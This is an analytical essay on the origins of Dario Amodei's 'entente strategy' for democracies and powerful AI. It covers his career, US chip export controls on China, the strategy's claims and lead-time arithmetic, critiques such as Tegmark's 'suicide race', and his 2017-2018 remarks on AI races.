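# Dario Amodei's entente strategy and its roots in his earlier views on China

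## Amodei, Anthropic and the American controls on chips for China

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed the entente strategy in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". It sets out how democracies should handle the arrival of powerful AI, which he defines as AI that is more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs in millions of copies. He also calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Under the strategy, a coalition of democracies would gain a lead in the technology, share the benefits with states that join, and deny its adversaries key resources, above all advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Among those adversaries, Amodei worries most about China.

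When Amodei wrote the essay, the United States had been restricting chip sales to China for two years, and he had been working on AI for ten. This raises the questions of how old the essay's ideas were and where he got them.

### Amodei's career

Amodei, a San Franciscan born in 1983, started out in physics. He was a graduate student at Princeton when his father died of a rare illness in 2006, and he switched from theoretical physics to biology. Within four years, a new treatment made the illness, which had killed half its patients, nearly always curable. Big Technology (2025), a newsletter whose profile of Amodei draws on more than two dozen interviews, treats this as the central fact of his life. He earned a doctorate in biophysics, for which he helped invent a better sensor for recording retinal cells, and then studied proteins in and around tumours at Stanford. He told the newsletter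 that the biology felt "beyond human scale". Understanding it all would take hundreds or thousands of researchers, and AI seemed to him the only technology that might do their work.

Amodei's first job outside a university was with Baidu, the Chinese search company. Baidu had given the Stanford researcher Andrew Ng a budget of $100 million to build an AI team, and Amodei worked in its Silicon Valley laboratory from November 2014 to October 2015. The team built a speech recogniser, Deep Speech 2, and trained it on 9,400 hours of recordings for Mandarin alone. Its accuracy kept rising smoothly as the team enlarged the model, the data and the computing power together.

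He then spent ten months at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, and joined OpenAI in 2016 to work on safety. There he led the development of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 and rose to vice president of research. In December 2020 he left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, having lost trust in OpenAI's leaders. The group founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in early 2021. The company listed its shares on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, and ended the day worth about $1.8 trillion.

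Anthropic bars users in China, and Chinese commenters often joke about what must have happened to Amodei during his year at Baidu. Accounts of office conflict there could suggest an explanation for his views on China. Big Technology writes that "meddling from powerbrokers in China" set off an exodus from the laboratory. *Anthropic创始人，到底在“百度”经历了什么？* (roughly, "What did Anthropic's founder actually go through at Baidu?"; 成, 2026) describes a contest between Ng's California team and the speech engineers of Baidu's search division in Beijing. The Beijing team narrowly won an internal test, but Ng still ended up in charge of that team.

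Amodei's year at Baidu's American laboratory proves nothing about his later views on China unless he or somebody who worked with him says it shaped them. Accounts of the conflict at the laboratory also differ. Big Technology reports that the laboratory was falling apart around the time Amodei left. According to 成, Ng's side was winning then, and Baidu folded the laboratory into other departments only in 2017, long after Amodei had gone.

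Amodei's only direct statement on whether his time at Baidu influenced his later stance is a denial. 虎嗅网's *百度最狠前员工* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that when a Bloomberg interviewer asked him about this, he answered "其实并没有" ("not really"). The report is second-hand and in translation, and people are not always good judges of what shaped them, but nothing on record suggests that Baidu did influence him. The closest evidence is an anecdote in Weinberg, Palazzolo and Efrati's *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic's Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley* (2026), a profile in the technology publication The Information. A former colleague recalled that Amodei refused to travel to China for fear of kidnapping. This was during his years at OpenAI, however, and neither the colleague nor the profile connects it to Baidu.

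What he did take from Baidu, by his own account, was the smooth curve.

### Why chips matter, and who makes them

Researchers call the chips and computing capacity used to train and run AI models compute. The curve that Amodei saw in speech recognition turned up again in language models, and he and his colleagues at OpenAI measured it in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that a model's error in predicting text (its "loss") falls as a power of the compute spent on training it:

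L(C) ∝ C^(−0.05)

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11 percent. Small reductions in loss went along with large gains in what the models could do, and the trend was regular enough to base plans on. In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a public conversation at the Council on Foreign Relations in early 2025, Amodei recalled that his group first measured the trends on models costing $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and forecast that they would continue for models costing up to $10 billion.

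If a model's quality depends on compute, a country that cannot buy chips should fall behind. Amodei concluded that cheaper training makes export controls, meaning government rules that forbid or license the sale of particular goods to particular countries, more important, even though it also helps laboratories with few chips. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls by about a factor of four each year, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had alarmed Washington with a strong model trained for a few million dollars. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train this year. Next year a laboratory short of chips can match it for $25 million, while a laboratory with plenty of chips can spend $100 million and get what would have cost $400 million the year before. Both have improved, and the one with more chips is still ahead.

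The arithmetic correctly shows that the side with more chips gets the better model, provided both sides are about equally good at everything else. It doesn't show how much that advantage matters. For many purposes, some of them military, last year's best model at a quarter of the price may be all a rival needs.

Very few companies can make these chips. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the leading ones, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. To print the finest circuits, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light of very short wavelength to draw patterns on silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds these machines. A government that can influence these firms can therefore limit how much compute a rival state obtains, a policy that can be called compute denial.

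China's position in the chip supply chain was stronger a few years ago than it is now. Allen (2025), a former Pentagon AI official now at a Washington think tank, described the change to the US Senate in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. By his account, the Chinese company Huawei had a TSMC-made AI chip on the market in 2019 that used a 7-nanometre manufacturing process, which Nvidia's AI chips reached only in 2020. SMIC, China's most advanced maker of processors, had reportedly ordered an EUV machine in 2018. The first Trump administration blocked the machine and then, in 2020, cut Huawei off from TSMC. When Allen testified in December 2025, SMIC had been stuck at 7 nanometres for years.

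### The rules of October 2022 and October 2023

On October 7, 2022 the Biden administration went much further and applied controls to China as a whole. The new rules covered advanced chips, the equipment for making chips, the software for designing them, and the components that go into the equipment. Allen (2023) calls these chokepoints in *Advanced Technology*, his earlier Senate testimony. Sellers now needed a licence, which officials would normally refuse.

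The part about chips mattered most for AI, but it had a loophole. The rule covered a chip only if it met two thresholds. Its processing power, measured in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved, had to reach 4,800, and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips had to reach 600 gigabytes per second. The reasoning was that training a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence at a given time) takes thousands of chips working together, so slow connections between them should undermine the training. Nvidia's best chip, the H100, easily exceeded both thresholds. Nvidia therefore made a version for China, the H800, which did the arithmetic of AI training just as fast but exchanged data at about 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the H100. Because the H800 fell below the second threshold, Nvidia could and did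 sell it legally to Chinese customers.

The Commerce Department closed the loophole on October 17, 2023. It dropped the data-speed threshold, so processing power alone could bring a chip under the rule. It also added a test of processing power per unit of chip area, to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to get the same capacity. The H100 and the H800 both score around 15,800 on the processing scale, more than three times the limit. The change ended legal sales of the H800 to China about a year after the first rules.

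How well all this worked is still in dispute. Allen thinks that without the controls the first cluster of a million AI chips might well have gone up in China, and he can cite Chinese executives in support. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's trouble was the chip bans and never money. Liang also said that Chinese firms need two to four times as much computing power for the same results, which Allen takes to be the penalty for using the H800 in place of the H100. (The figure is Liang's and the explanation is Allen's.)

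One argument against the controls is that chips are smuggled. Chips are small and numerous, which makes them harder to track than chipmaking machines, which are huge and sold in small numbers. Allen told senators in 2023 that China flagrantly evaded the chip controls and "too often succeeds". Another objection is that controls push China to build its own industry. Allen grants that they made China want to. Starting in 2019, before any significant controls applied to it, the Chinese memory maker YMTC had more than 800 people from its own staff and its suppliers working full time on replacing American parts. But he doubts that wanting to is enough, and points out that China came to dominate solar cells without the spur of export controls. Allen supports the policy, though critically, and says himself that anecdotes like these cannot settle what would have happened without the controls.

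When Amodei's essay appeared in October 2024, denying China compute had been American policy for two years, under a president who was still in office, and Amodei had not invented it. A call for chip controls made after October 2022 might reflect his own conviction or agreement with existing policy. An earlier call would be much better evidence of what he himself believed.

### Change of mind, old conviction, or something that grew

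Amodei could have arrived at the entente strategy in three ways. He may have changed his mind, having once thought that democracies should not race China for AI, or that the two sides could cooperate. He may have held the view for years and decided in 2024 to say it in public. Or he may have developed it in stages, holding some parts early and adding others as the technology and the politics changed.

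The best evidence that Amodei changed his mind would be an earlier statement that contradicts the essay, followed by a shift with a clear date and, ideally, a reason he gave for it. Silence before 2024 would not be enough, because many people hold opinions about China that they have never published.

To show that Amodei's conviction is an old one, we would need to find the same belief in an earlier record that he did not prepare for the 2024 audience, such as a memo, a founding document, sworn testimony or a colleague's notes from the time. Later recollections are weaker evidence. At the Council on Foreign Relations in 2025, Amodei said that he and his future co-founders first realised that AI would probably have "very serious national security implications" when they saw the scaling results of 2019 and 2020. This is useful, but he said it after the essay, and worrying about national security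 is not the same as planning a coalition against China. The written record from his OpenAI years may also leave out some of his thinking. Weinberg, Palazzolo and Efrati report that he often wrote memos on a computer with no network connection and distributed them on paper.

The answer that Amodei's views grew by stages needs the most care, because almost anybody's opinions fit it if it is stated vaguely. To mean something, it has to predict that some of the essay's claims should turn up early, while others should at first be missing from places where he had every reason to make them, and then appear. Each claim has to be dated separately, because one can believe that AI is dangerous, or that China might steal it, without believing that democracies should use it to gain military superiority.

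In September 2026 the Chinese state newspaper Global Times published *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), which makes its accusation in the headline. Even if the newspaper is untrustworthy, Anthropic does have a commercial interest in the controls, because Chinese laboratories compete with it and a rule that holds them back benefits the company whatever Amodei believes. But Anthropic also has some incentive not to support the controls. In Chang's *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), a Bloomberg interview, Amodei said that some of the chipmakers his company works with disagree with him about the controls and surely wish he would keep quiet.

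Evidence that Amodei stood to gain would not settle which of the three answers is right, because a commercial motive is compatible with all of them. It could have changed his mind, given him a reason to publish what he already thought, or gradually shifted his position as the company grew. The dates of his views are slightly more useful evidence. Anything he demonstrably believed before 2021 cannot have come from Anthropic's interests, because Anthropic did not exist, although OpenAI had taken $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019 and had interests of its own.

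## What the October 2024 essay proposes and how its argument works

The entente strategy takes up three paragraphs of a very long essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei writes mostly about medicine, mental health, poverty and work, and about how good the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives could be if everything went right. He turns to international politics in the fourth of five parts, "Peace and governance", where his tone changes because he does not expect AI to help on its own.

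### Why AI does not favour democracy by itself

Amodei expects AI to improve health almost automatically, because more intelligence speeds up research and medical researchers face no opponent who can use AI against them. Politics is different because human conflict is adversarial, so AI can help a dictatorship in the same ways it helps a democracy. He thinks it may even favor dictatorships, since it should make propaganda and surveillance much better and autocrats rely on both.

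He also doubts that progress brings freedom, and gives examples of past optimism. At the start of the twentieth century, people thought they had left war behind. At the end of the Cold War, the American political theorist Francis Fukuyama wrote about a final triumph of liberal democracy, which has not come. American policymakers believed that trade would make China more liberal as it grew richer, but it did not. At the time of the Arab Spring, many people expected the internet to weaken dictators, but it may have strengthened them. The trade example is the only place in this part of the essay where Amodei names China. In the passage on the entente he writes of "adversaries" and "autocracies".

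Amodei concludes that people who want AI to favour democracy will have to fight for it. But he thinks AI may favour democracy everywhere, even inside dictatorships, if democracies control the most powerful AI. Democratic governments could then counter hostile propaganda and offer information and AI services that autocracies lack the skill to block. Every dissident could carry an AI better at toppling dictators than Srđa Popović, who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. The outcome therefore depends heavily on who has the best AI when it first becomes powerful, which Amodei thought could happen as early as 2026.

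### The seven claims

Amodei calls the entente strategy his "current guess" at how democracies can gain the advantage. He says he has professional experience in biology and neuroscience and an informed amateur's knowledge of development economics, but no expertise in international relations, and that a group of experts could write a much better version of the essay. His proposal is easiest to examine as seven claims: danger, lead, denial, speed, coalition, military superiority and the final bargain. A reader could accept some of these and reject others.

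Amodei claims that powerful AI in the hands of authoritarian states would be a disaster. He fears that such states might overpower the democracies and that they would abuse their own people, but he barely argues for either and writes that the prospect "seems too terrible to contemplate". Deterring an attack requires democracies to be strong enough, while protecting people in China from their own government requires changing how that government behaves, which is far more ambitious.

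Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* replies to Amodei's January 2026 essay, but one of its objections applies equally to the 2024 essay. It argues that authoritarianism concerns how a country treats its own citizens, and that outsiders should ask instead whether the country is aggressive. By that test, the magazine considers the United States much more dangerous than China. The distinction is good, but past behaviour may be a poor guide. A government that attacked nobody while it was weaker might act differently with a country of geniuses at its disposal, and so might a US government.

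The essay argues that democracies need to be ahead when someone creates powerful AI, so that they can set the terms on which it is introduced. North (2025), in a passage-by-passage commentary on the essay, finds this naive. He writes that hostile governments could do great harm with primitive AI, much as a dirty bomb in a suitcase could do almost as much damage as a missile. This is a fair point about sabotage and propaganda, but it matters less for conquest, which depends on relative strength.

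The denial Amodei has in mind covers the chips and chipmaking equipment that the United States was already withholding from China. He writes of "blocking or delaying" access to them, and delay would be enough for him. In February 2025, Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, raised Nvidia's argument that the controls only create customers for Huawei. Amodei replied that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up over 10 to 15 years, but that the critical period would come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest. He was especially concerned about equipment, because a country with the right machines can keep making chips to train one model after another.

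The essay makes the speed claim in two words, "scaling quickly". Scaling means training larger models on more compute, so the democracies would speed up their own development as well as hold back their rivals. The case for denial doesn't require this, because a government could refuse to sell China chips and still tell its own companies to take their time. This is the hardest of the seven claims to reconcile with a fear of AI races.

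The United States can deny adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment much more effectively with allies, because TSMC is Taiwanese and ASML is Dutch. It hardly needs a coalition for compute alone, since *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* puts its share of the world's AI compute at about 75 percent, against 15 percent for China and 5 percent for the European Union. Amodei also wants the coalition to grow by offering the benefits of powerful AI to more and more countries in exchange for their support for its strategy to promote democracy. The idea has since gained followers in Washington. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, apply it to data centres and write that democracies have "a narrow window to pull ahead".

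The proposal goes beyond defence, since the coalition would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick to go with the carrot of shared benefits. He does not describe the weapons in the essay, though he mentioned drone swarms and intelligence analysis to ChinaTalk. The entente passage also does not set limits on what democracies may do with such power. He took up that question in his 2026 essay, as The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reported.

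The strategy is supposed to end with a bargain. As more countries join the coalition, its worst adversaries become isolated, until they would do better to accept the offer the others took. They would stop competing with the democracies in return for the benefits of AI, and they would avoid fighting a stronger enemy. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the plan was not simply to crush adversaries, which he doubted would even work. He said that the American lead would last two years at most, so the world would eventually need some kind of international governance of AI, and he hoped the United States would negotiate it from a position of strength.

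### "Atoms for Peace" and the "eternal 1991"

Amodei compares the coalition's offer to "Atoms for Peace", the programme that President Dwight Eisenhower announced at the United Nations in December 1953. The United States offered to help other countries use nuclear technology for energy, medicine and research, on condition that they used it peacefully. The programme led to the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

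Atoms for Peace is an awkward precedent. North suggests that the programme was a disappointment, since the world got nuclear medicine but the nuclear stand-off continued. A more serious problem is that peaceful equipment could also help a country build a bomb. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use and that used heavy water from the United States.

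Amodei's answer to this, in the case of AI, is for the coalition to keep the model on its own computers and rent out access over the internet. A Chinese laboratory could use it to search for a cancer drug, and the company running it could refuse requests about hydrogen bombs or finding nuclear submarines. Such filters are imperfect, but the company could cut off a customer more easily than a supplier could take back a reactor.

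A month before Amodei's essay, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) made a similar proposal, a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI, a condition that an autocracy could in principle meet. Amodei instead asks members to support the promotion of democracy, which is an odd condition to set for a one-party state. When he discusses the adversaries, though, he describes a smaller demand, that they give up competing with the democracies.

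If everything works, Amodei writes, the result could be an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union dissolved that year, leaving the democracies without a serious rival, and he imagines their advantage becoming permanent. Yet the lead he asks for may be "just a temporary one". It is supposed to become lasting mainly through the final bargain, because a rival that has not agreed to stop competing will keep trying to catch up.

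### The name from RAND

Amodei writes in a footnote that the name "entente strategy" comes from the title of a forthcoming paper by RAND, a research organisation that has advised the American military since the 1940s, and that the paper "lays out roughly the strategy I describe". RAND does not seem to have published a paper with that title. It may have abandoned the paper, renamed it or given it only to officials.

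The most similar published work is *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, in which Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) urged the United States to work with its allies to "secure democratic advantage" in frontier AI. It appeared two months after Amodei's essay, and RAND's president, Jason Matheny, was one of its four authors. However, there is no evidence that it developed from the paper in the footnote.

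RAND has no single view on the matter. In the RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster however the technology develops, and they say explicitly that their strategy is not one for winning the race.

The footnote shows that the strategy was circulating among American security researchers by the autumn of 2024 and that Amodei knew of their work before he published. It doesn't show who influenced whom. Amodei may have learned the strategy from RAND, or he may have already had the idea and found a name for it there.

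### How a lead is supposed to buy safety

Amodei and others who worked on AI safety had warned for years about race dynamics, the pressure on rivals to cut safety work because each fears the other will get ahead. On ChinaTalk, Schneider asked him how he had gone from that concern to supporting export controls. Amodei said the two positions were not really opposed, and his explanation is the best account he has given of how the strategy fits together.

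Suppose that the United States and China are level. Each has strong economic and military reasons to press on, and neither can stop to make its systems safe without falling behind. Opponents of AI regulation in America say that it would simply let China jump ahead, and Amodei called that argument "absolutely correct". Now suppose that the United States is two years ahead. It could spend six months of that time on making its AI safe and still be in front. (He had spoken to senators of "breathing room" in 2023, and he told Schneider that his wish to keep America ahead was nothing new.)

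If L is the lead in months and S is the time that the leader spends on safety, the leader is left with a margin of

M = L − S

The margin is 18 months if L = 24 and S = 6, but any pause puts the leader behind if L = 0.

Amodei sees two ways for the leader to increase L: speeding up or slowing the rival down. He prefers slowing the rival, and an example shows why. Suppose American companies are 36 months from powerful AI and Chinese companies are 48 months from it, a lead of 12 months. If the Americans speed up by 12 months, their lead grows to 24 months, and after a six-month pause they release powerful AI 30 months from now. If export controls instead delay the Chinese by 12 months, the lead also grows to 24 months, but the Americans release after the same pause 42 months from now. Slowing the rival therefore leaves an extra year for safety research and for governments to prepare. Speeding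 up, even with the pause, brings the release six months earlier than doing nothing would.

Six months spent studying the finished system may be worth more than a year spent studying weaker ones. Still, denial generally supports Amodei's case for safety, while speed undermines it. He partly concedes this, telling Schneider that some acceleration would be necessary but that more of it would leave less time to be careful.

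Amodei prefers to rely on a lead in AI rather than a treaty because he doubts that a treaty would hold. A law can bind all Western companies, but no higher authority can bind the United States and China. As he understood it, American officials had raised AI safety with the Chinese side and found little interest. He thought that agreements might make things 10 percent safer, and that the two countries should pursue them for that gain.

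### When the numbers fail

Amodei's example varies only the lead, which is the time between the leader finishing powerful AI and the rival finishing it. The table below varies other things too. A negative margin means the leader has fallen behind.

| What happens | Lead (months) | Spent on safety | Margin left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's example | 24 | 6 | 18 |
| The two sides are level | 0 | 6 | −6 |
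| The rival doubles its pace in response to controls | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| The rival quadruples its pace | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| The rival steals the finished model | 0 | 6 | −6 |
| Safety takes three years | 24 | 36 | −12 |
| The leader spends the lead on capability | 24 | 0 | 24 |

A two-year lead survives a doubling of the rival's pace, and it is hard to see how a country short of chips could quadruple its pace. But two years is the largest lead Amodei considers feasible, so his example is a best case. In a later policy paper about the competition in 2028, Anthropic put the achievable lead at 12 to 24 months. If the lead is 12 months and the rival doubles its pace, the six-month pause uses up the whole lead. Controls help only if they slow the rival more than they push it to speed up.

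Theft could erase a lead of any length. Amodei thinks it would be "quite challenging" but possible to keep the best models out of a hostile state's hands for two years, with help from American counterintelligence and from the models themselves, which are getting better at defending computers. The leader also has to know how far ahead it is. DeepSeek surprised much of Washington, although Amodei says Anthropic had been watching it for more than a year.

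The last row of the table leaves the biggest margin, but it is the most worrying. A country with a lead can stop to make its AI safe, but it doesn't have to. If its companies use the two years to build even more powerful AI, the country stays ahead and nobody has done the safety work. The companies are also racing one another. A firm two years ahead of China may be only two months ahead of a competitor in its own country, so it could spend only two months on safety, not six, before that competitor caught up. Amodei replies that a law can make all the companies slow down together. That is true, but the six months would then depend on somebody passing the law, and the strategy he set out in 2024 did not include one.

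### Tegmark's suicide race

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who leads an AI safety research group there, attacked the strategy in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) within about a week of the essay's publication. He took "scaling quickly" to mean racing, and argued that if the democracies race, China almost certainly will too, and both sides will cut corners on safety.

Tegmark thinks this race would be worse than an arms race, whose winner at least ends up better off than the loser. He calls it a suicide race because both sides would be racing to build AI that nobody can control, and both would lose as soon as either one built it.

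Tegmark's case rests on a forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all mental tasks at least as well as people, will probably arrive before anybody knows how to control it. In his view, most research on alignment, the effort to give AI the goals its makers intend, has only trained language models not to say bad things, which is different from training them not to have bad goals. Researchers cannot yet measure a model's goals or even define them properly. Tegmark also expects the first AGI to combine language models with memory, tools and other software, and he considers research on controlling such hybrids extremely primitive. He challenged anybody who disagreed to publish a plan.

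Tegmark also proposed an alternative, "Tool AI", his term for AI that people can control and that helps them with specific goals, such as developing medicines or preventing road deaths. Governments would set binding safety standards for it, as they do for drugs and aircraft, and companies could build whatever met the standards as fast as they liked. Developers of AGI would have to offer numerical guarantees like those regulators demand for jet engines, whose failure rate must be below 0.0001 percent per hour. Until they could, AGI would stay off the market, and the rules would also cover its development. He thinks that the United States and China would each adopt such standards out of self-interest, without needing a treaty first, and would later have good reason to harmonise them and press other countries to adopt them.

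How much this weakens the lead-time argument depends on how long it takes to make AI safe. A two-year lead is ample if six months is enough, but Amodei offers that figure as an illustration and gives no evidence for it. Tegmark is prepared to wait a couple of decades for AGI, which is far longer than any lead Amodei considers feasible.

Tegmark's argument also has a gap. If both governments were convinced that AGI would escape their control, neither would build it, and there would be no race to prevent. But governments that are unsure, or that trust their own engineers to manage AGI, would see an ordinary arms race and have good reason to enter it. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the arguments about dangerous AI were good enough to worry him but nowhere near good enough to make two competing superpowers stop. He said people who want a pause should make finding truly compelling evidence their first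 task, and he allowed that such evidence could change things. So he and Tegmark mostly disagree about whether this is a suicide race, and much less about what to do if it is.

A commenter on Tegmark's essay thought the crux was whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. The commenter put Amodei's estimate of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 25 percent, and suspected that he would put the chance of permanent authoritarianism at 50 to 75 percent if nobody acted to prevent it. The second figure is only a guess about Amodei's view. On those numbers, the entente is a reasonable gamble for someone who considers the two outcomes equally bad and trusts the strategy to prevent a dictatorship, but it is a terrible gamble if the chance of losing control is 90 percent.

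### Defensive steps that look like aggression

In what scholars of international relations call the security dilemma, a state that arms itself purely for defence may look to its neighbour as though it is preparing to attack. The neighbour then arms too, which seems to confirm the first state's fears, and both end up less safe. Current Affairs complains that Amodei does not discuss this problem in his 2026 essay, and he does not discuss it in "Peace and governance" either. The magazine is also alarmed by the word "entente", which recalls the alliance of Britain, France and Russia before the First World War, when two armed blocs turned a local crisis into a general war.

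Amodei's proposal is especially open to this objection, because much of it would look threatening even to Chinese leaders who understood it perfectly. The coalition would withhold chips from its adversaries, isolate them and seek military superiority. It might also supply their citizens with uncensored AI, which Amodei says can give people "powerful tools for undermining repressive governments". He calls the outcome he hopes for an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

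The table allowed for a threatened rival that works faster, but a threatened rival might also attack. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* applies what the political scientist James Fearon called a commitment problem. If one state is about to build a superweapon, another may want to strike first because it cannot trust a promise that the weapon will go unused. The rival could also sabotage the leader's work. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, discuss a proposal called "mutually assured AI malfunction", under which states would sabotage any rival that made an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone. Sabotage that set the leader back by 18 months would erase what remains of Amodei's two-year lead after the safety work. Aiming for a longer lead might not help, since it would give the rival more time and more reason to act.

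Amodei can reply that holding back would not remove the danger. He expects the United States and China to race by default, and if he is right, restraint by the democracies would give away their lead. The security dilemma is a good reason for restraint only if the other side would also hold back.

He can also point out that the final bargain gives the rival a peaceful way out, but Fearon's commitment problem applies to the bargain too. China would have to stop competing and rely on AI that runs on its adversaries' computers. When Schneider asked about Chinese companies that rent chips in Western data centres, Amodei said this worried him less than chip exports because the owner can cut off access instantly. The Chinese government would know that too, and after giving up its own programme it would have only the coalition's word that access would continue.

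## What he said about races and China at OpenAI, 2016 to 2020

On November 1, 2017, Amodei, then a research scientist at OpenAI, warned a national security audience in Washington that "technology races can raise the risk of safety catastrophes". Seven years later he proposed that democracies scale quickly and stay ahead, so the 2017 remark is an obvious candidate for evidence that he changed his mind.

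### The Washington summit

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank that works mostly on defence, organised the event. The programme, CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Summit* (2017), lists a talk by Amodei on AI safety and cybersecurity, followed by a panel on the same subject. Jack Clark, who ran strategy and communications at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic with Amodei, spoke about policy. CNAS wrote that the United States must take its opportunities to "stay ahead of competitors".

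People in Washington were already talking about an AI arms race. In July the Chinese government had published a plan to catch up in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become a global leader by 2030, according to Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*. Vladimir Putin had said that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and Elon Musk had called national competition in AI the most likely cause of a third world war. CNAS's *National Competition in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) cited the two remarks together five weeks before the summit. Musk was one of OpenAI's main donors, so Amodei almost certainly knew about the subject.

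If he had, he would have heard about it in the keynote, where Eric Schmidt, the executive chairman of Google's parent company, spoke about China at length. According to the transcript, CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address* (2017), Schmidt said that by 2025 the Chinese "will be better than us", a stronger claim than the plan made. He called for a national effort like the one that followed Sputnik. He also wanted more money for basic research and easier immigration for gifted computer scientists, including Iranians.

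Schmidt was arguing for two of the seven claims, lead and speed, and his remedies did not yet include denial. By 2021 a federal commission he chaired was recommending tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment, as Transformer's critical history of the idea, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, recounts.

The programme lists Amodei's talk directly after Schmidt's. Amodei's line about races comes second-hand, from a podcaster who in 2026 was recalling a video clip, and it may be a paraphrase. "Technology races" could mean races between companies, countries or both, and it is unclear whether Amodei named China. But an audience that had just heard Schmidt would have thought of the United States and China whatever Amodei meant, and he must have known that.

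Amodei warned that races can make accidents more likely, which is a modest claim. In his surviving remarks, he did not say that a country should stay out of a race or let someone else win.

### The interview with 80,000 Hours

A much fuller record is a long podcast interview with Amodei, published in July 2017 by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, Wiblin (2017) asked him about the dangers of AGI, arms races, and whether it would be better for AGI to come sooner or later.

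Amodei first discussed the danger of accidents, which at the extreme could destroy humanity. He thought this was possible but disagreed with people who thought it likely. He then said that even if researchers made AGI safe, somebody might misuse it: a disturbed individual, an organisation, or a "nation state whose views are not aligned with humanity".

That phrase is an early but vague version of the danger claim. He named no country and did not distinguish autocracies from democracies, so the description could fit an American government as well as a Chinese one.

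Wiblin then asked how to get all the players to cooperate and avoid an arms race in which they neglected safety. Amodei answered by talking about laboratories. OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, had just published a joint paper on training AI from human preferences, partly to get the two organisations working together. He had known some of DeepMind's founders for a while, and he thought that friends could sort out a disagreement before fear took over. He wondered whether this would still work with many more organisations, and with others that joined in once they saw how powerful AI was. He hoped it would, but said it would not be easy.

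Those "others" may have included governments, since he had just said that governments would some day have something to say about AGI. But his remedy for a race was friendship between the competitors, and his examples were all companies and researchers he knew.

China came up once, when Wiblin was going through places where a listener might look for work. He asked whether Amodei had missed any government projects, or "Anything in China?" Amodei said there was nothing he was aware of and mentioned two small research institutes in Berkeley and Oxford. The question was about jobs, and Amodei knew from working for Baidu that China had AI researchers, so his answer was not an opinion about Chinese ambitions.

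Amodei told Wiblin that a couple of years earlier he had often argued that it would be good to build AGI while the world was relatively peaceful, but by 2017 he was no longer sure it was. When Wiblin brought up North Korea's missiles, Amodei agreed they were concerning, then turned to the past year's political instability in the West. He wanted AGI to arrive in a stable world with intelligent, reasonable leaders. If the world was getting steadily worse, he said, it might be bad to wait too long.

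In 2017 he already believed that politics should affect how soon one wants AGI, and he could see a case for hurrying. But he was concerned with the political conditions in which AGI would arrive, whereas in the 2024 essay he is concerned with which governments will have it first. At the time, he was about as worried about the state of Western governments as about that of any others.

Part of Amodei's later argument appears in his interview with Wiblin. He said that on pure safety grounds more time is always better, but that some of the hardest safety problems might be impossible to solve until the last couple of years before AGI. In that case a general delay would only postpone the rush at the end. This matters for the lead-time argument because a lead gives a developer more time in those last years, when the system is nearly finished and can be studied. Amodei did not make that argument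 for a lead in the interview.

His view of who should benefit from AGI was further from the one in his 2024 essay. He had not chosen the name OpenAI, but he understood "open" to mean that the benefits of AGI should go to everyone. The coalition proposed in the essay would offer them first to countries that support its strategy.

In February 2018 Amodei and 25 co-authors from OpenAI, CNAS and other organisations published a more pointed paper, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They warned that AI would make surveillance and propaganda cheaper and more effective, and wrote that these concerns were most serious in authoritarian states, though democracies would suffer too. Amodei made nearly the same observation in 2024 when he explained why AI might favour dictators. We can't tell which co-author contributed the idea, but by signing the paper Amodei publicly endorsed part of the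 danger claim more than six years before the essay.

### The OpenAI Charter

OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of the principles it would follow, in April 2018. It worried about the late stages of AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

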